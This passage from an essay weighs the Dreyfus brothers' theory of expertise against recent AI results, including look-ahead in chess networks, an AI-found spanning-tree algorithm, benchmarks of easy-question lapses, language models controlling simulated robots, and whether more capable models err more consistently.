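A network that chooses a chess move in one pass may still look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network in tactical positions with a single best line. A simple program could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers disturbed the numbers for the squares involved in those future moves, the network's choice of move suffered unusually badly, so it was using them. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of several lines being considered at once, though the results varied greatly between positions.

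A choice that looks purely intuitive from outside can therefore involve a short calculation. The same may be true when a grandmaster reports that a move just popped up, but results from a network can't establish that. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned preferences can override what it has calculated by looking ahead, much as a familiar checkmate kept strong human players from seeing a shorter one.

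The Dreyfuses also held that nobody could describe an expert's trained brain in terms of the expert's field. Researchers can inspect a network much more closely than a brain, and they have partly managed to describe one in this way. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split Leela's internal activity into thousands of simpler components and tried to state in chess terms when each becomes active. Some respond to facts that a beginner could pick out, such as the position of an enemy knight. Others respond to patterns closer to the Dreyfuses' aspects, such as an enemy rook or queen that threatens to give check along a partly open line. When that last component was active, the researchers' description was correct 98 per cent of the time, but the component was active in only about 40 per cent of the cases that fitted the description.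 The descriptions are good approximations that leave a lot out, as Papert expected of any attempt to explain a block-sorting program in terms of blocks.

The method also helped Lin and colleagues explain an error. In one position White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. They traced the error to components that gave too much weight to a defensive problem around one of White's pawns. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) shows more impressive cases, in which a network recognises a trapped piece or a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. Trapped pieces and fortresses are aspects in the Dreyfuses' sense.

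### New ideas and long tasks

Language models are not confined to isolated fields like chess and Go, the sort that the brothers exempted. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them further on feedback, such as whether an answer was correct. The leading models also write out steps of reasoning before they answer, so they combine quick responses with something like calculation. The Dreyfuses' account raises the question of whether such systems show intuition, meaning skilled responses without step-by-step working, and initiative, meaning finding out what matters without being told.

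In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, one of the oldest in computer science. The problem is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map. A simple method is to keep adding the cheapest road that does not close a loop, but this requires sorting the roads by price, which takes more time per road as the map grows. For decades nobody knew whether a method without random choices could take time proportional to the number of roads. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

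Judged by its results, this is expert work, and no set of rules specifies how to find such an algorithm. It is harder to tell whether the algorithm came from intuition, because the finished version doesn't show whether its main idea came at once or after many failed attempts. The model showed initiative in choosing its approach, since humans contributed very little to the ideas. But the problem was already famous, so the model did not have to discover that it was worth solving.

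Everyday research work gives a broader sample. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own coding agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer, speed up its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

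Their success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring means watching for signs that something has gone wrong, a skill that Kahneman and Klein regard as typical of experts, so the agents can do more than follow instructions. They also need some initiative to work for hours without help. But researchers chose the tasks, so the figures can't show whether the agents would pick worthwhile ones themselves. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

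### Lapses on easy questions

The models that solve such problems also make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. People given the first question of each group answered 91 per cent correctly, usually in about a minute.

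Eighteen models tried each question six times. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right on all sixteen attempts at a group of four questions, with four attempts at each. The five best averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92 per cent. The researchers did not test people repeatedly, so the results can't show whether the models are less consistent than people. They also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrongly, so the scores understate how models do on easy questions in general.

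About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason more, its score for consistent success rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. The Dreyfuses expected machines to calculate well and see badly, and this result still fits that. But they would not have expected the best model to reach 90 per cent on the visual questions when all sixteen attempts had to be correct.

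In 8 per cent of its wrong answers, the model had answered a more familiar question than the one it was asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed a crucial detail. This resembles the Einstellung effect in strong chess players.

### Language models with robot bodies

The Dreyfuses' argument relies most on the role of the body, so tests with robots are the most relevant to it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models practised each task five times and then tried it ten times in new rooms.

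GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model reached the goal in every attempt at the walking task without hitting a package. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

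The models failed at tasks that most adults do without thinking, though they easily worked out the sum or the melody. The way they practised may be part of the reason. After the five practice runs, a model kept only the notes and computer code it had written, and its connections did not change, so it approached the real attempts much as a beginner approaches a task with written instructions. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by a researcher at MIT, adds that language models are slow because they think between commands. Working this way is skilled calculation more than intuition, and the models showed no initiative in choosing goals, since every task came with one.

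Robots can also learn through changes to a network, which is closer to what the Dreyfuses meant by experience. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a network on the recordings. Robots have learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way using only cameras, although he had expected them to need a sense of touch. If bodily skill depended on feeling, as the Dreyfuses' descriptions of driving suggest, the robots should not have been able to do these tasks.

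Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain proposed a similar division of work in skilled people. Progress has been fast since then. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot systems, language models held the top two places in its index by late November, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months.

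A model can recognise an object without knowing how to handle it. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！*, describes an October test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot smoothly with both hands. An experienced cook sees a pot as something to lift by the handles, and Dreyfus thought that this kind of meaning came only from having a body. The model's mistake supports him, but a sentence easily corrected it, which suggests that the missing knowledge was small.

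### Vindicated on rules, challenged on bodies

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that systems that learn from examples succeed where symbolic AI failed because, as Dreyfus had said, the world does not come divided into neat facts. But he thought that they only reckon and do not judge, since judgement requires being committed to the world and caring about getting it right. Smith took this view of judgement from John Haugeland.

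The Berkeley philosopher Alva Noë extended this side of the argument in his 2024 *Aeon* essay *Rage against the machine*. He held that computers can't think, because thinking involves resistance. People care about what they do, and they question and change the practices they take part in, whereas a computer only operates within them. The spanning-tree algorithm is some evidence against a strong reading of this claim, because it changed what researchers thought possible. Noë could answer that the practice came from the people who posed the problem and cared about the solution.

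In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, posted online in 2024, David Chalmers argued that a being could in principle think without any senses, so a language model's lack of a body does not show that it can't think. As of 2026, models that learned mostly from text and images can prove theorems and write software, which counts against Dreyfus's view that a machine needs human-like needs and a body to pick out what is relevant. Dreyfus's defenders can reply that the text came from people with bodies and needs, so the models got their sense of relevance from us. Collins's colour-blind participants learned the language of colour in much the same way.

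Sharkey, who compares Dreyfus with the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, argues that Dreyfus thought of intelligence too much in terms of perception. In Sharkey's view, this left him too receptive to neural networks, which reduce intelligence to electrical events. Dreyfus welcomed networks as an alternative to rules, but in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) he held that a machine would need something like our bodies and concerns before things could matter to it as they do to us.

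Performance scores cannot show whether anything matters to machines that learn from examples, so whether these machines are experts remains an open question for anyone who thinks that an expert must care. If caring is only a way to learn what is relevant, the results so far suggest that there are other ways to learn it.

### Foreseeing a learned system's mistakes

An observer who knows an expert system's rules can work out where it will go wrong, as John McCarthy did when he considered how MYCIN would treat cholera. A neural network has no such list of rules, so people have to guess from what they have seen it do. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Human expectations were some guide, because the models were wrong more often on questions that people considered harder. But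 even on the easiest questions, the models were not reliable enough to trust completely. Larger and more heavily trained models declined to answer less often and gave more wrong answers instead, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a person or model answered one question and predicting whether the same person or model would answer another correctly. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions that people chose to trust them with, because a good answer to one question made people too confident about others. The Dreyfuses worried about how a network generalises from its examples, but people judging a network also have to generalise from examples of its behaviour.

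The models in both studies are now far behind the best, but the mismatch remains. Kelly and colleagues compared categories of question and found that the ones people found harder were generally easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did very well at counting objects, which the models often got wrong. Zhou and colleagues' models, like people, had done worse on harder questions. The two results are compatible because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that had fooled models. They show that how hard people find a question is a poor guide to the errors models still make.

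Among the twelve best models, failing one question in a group of four similar questions only weakly predicted failing the others. When a model had trouble with a group, it was usually with just one question. Different models tended to fail the same questions, however. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants combined had only 11 failures.

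The Dreyfuses feared that networks trained on the same cases would each generalise in its own way. These models came from three companies, but they often generalised in similar ways that differed from people's, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text and images. Other models' results on a particular picture are therefore a better guide to whether a model will fail on it than the model's own success with similar pictures.

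Predictions can also fail when a model moves from words to actions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, which someone who had read its written answers would have had no reason to expect. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rate doesn't measure how often this would happen in a home.

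### Whether abler models are more consistent

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. He had asked colleagues to rank animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence and by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single goal. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings reflect only a few people's impressions, and people may notice more of a complicated agent's conflicting aims.

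Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They split a model's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. They defined incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. Someone who had watched both models could predict the first one's next answer exactly, but couldn't tell whether the second would answer 6 or 14.

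Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones. The theory therefore holds only in part, because more capable models do not become erratic in general, though their remaining errors on very hard problems are often inconsistent.

Kelly and colleagues' easy questions allow a rough check of how many of a model's errors are systematic. A failure is systematic if the model fails the question on every attempt, and partly chance if it fails only on some. Dividing the chance of failing all four attempts by the chance of failing a single attempt gives the approximate share of errors that are persistent.

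| Model | Fails on one try | Fails on all four tries | Persistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

More capable models made fewer mistakes of both kinds. The persistent share of errors changed little with ability, staying between about 50 and 70 per cent for every model except GPT-6.2 Astra, whose few errors were almost all persistent. More reasoning also made models more consistent here, whereas it went with more scatter in Hägele and colleagues' tests, perhaps because easy questions leave less room for a long chain of thought to go off course.

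The persistence of errors also helps to explain the scores on sixteen attempts. The five best models had an average success rate of about 97 per cent. If their errors had been random, they would have got all sixteen attempts right only about 60 per cent of the time. They did so 86 per cent of the time, because their errors were concentrated on a few questions that they failed repeatedly. A user who has found one of those questions can predict with some confidence that the model will fail it again, but finding them takes testing because they look no harder than the rest.
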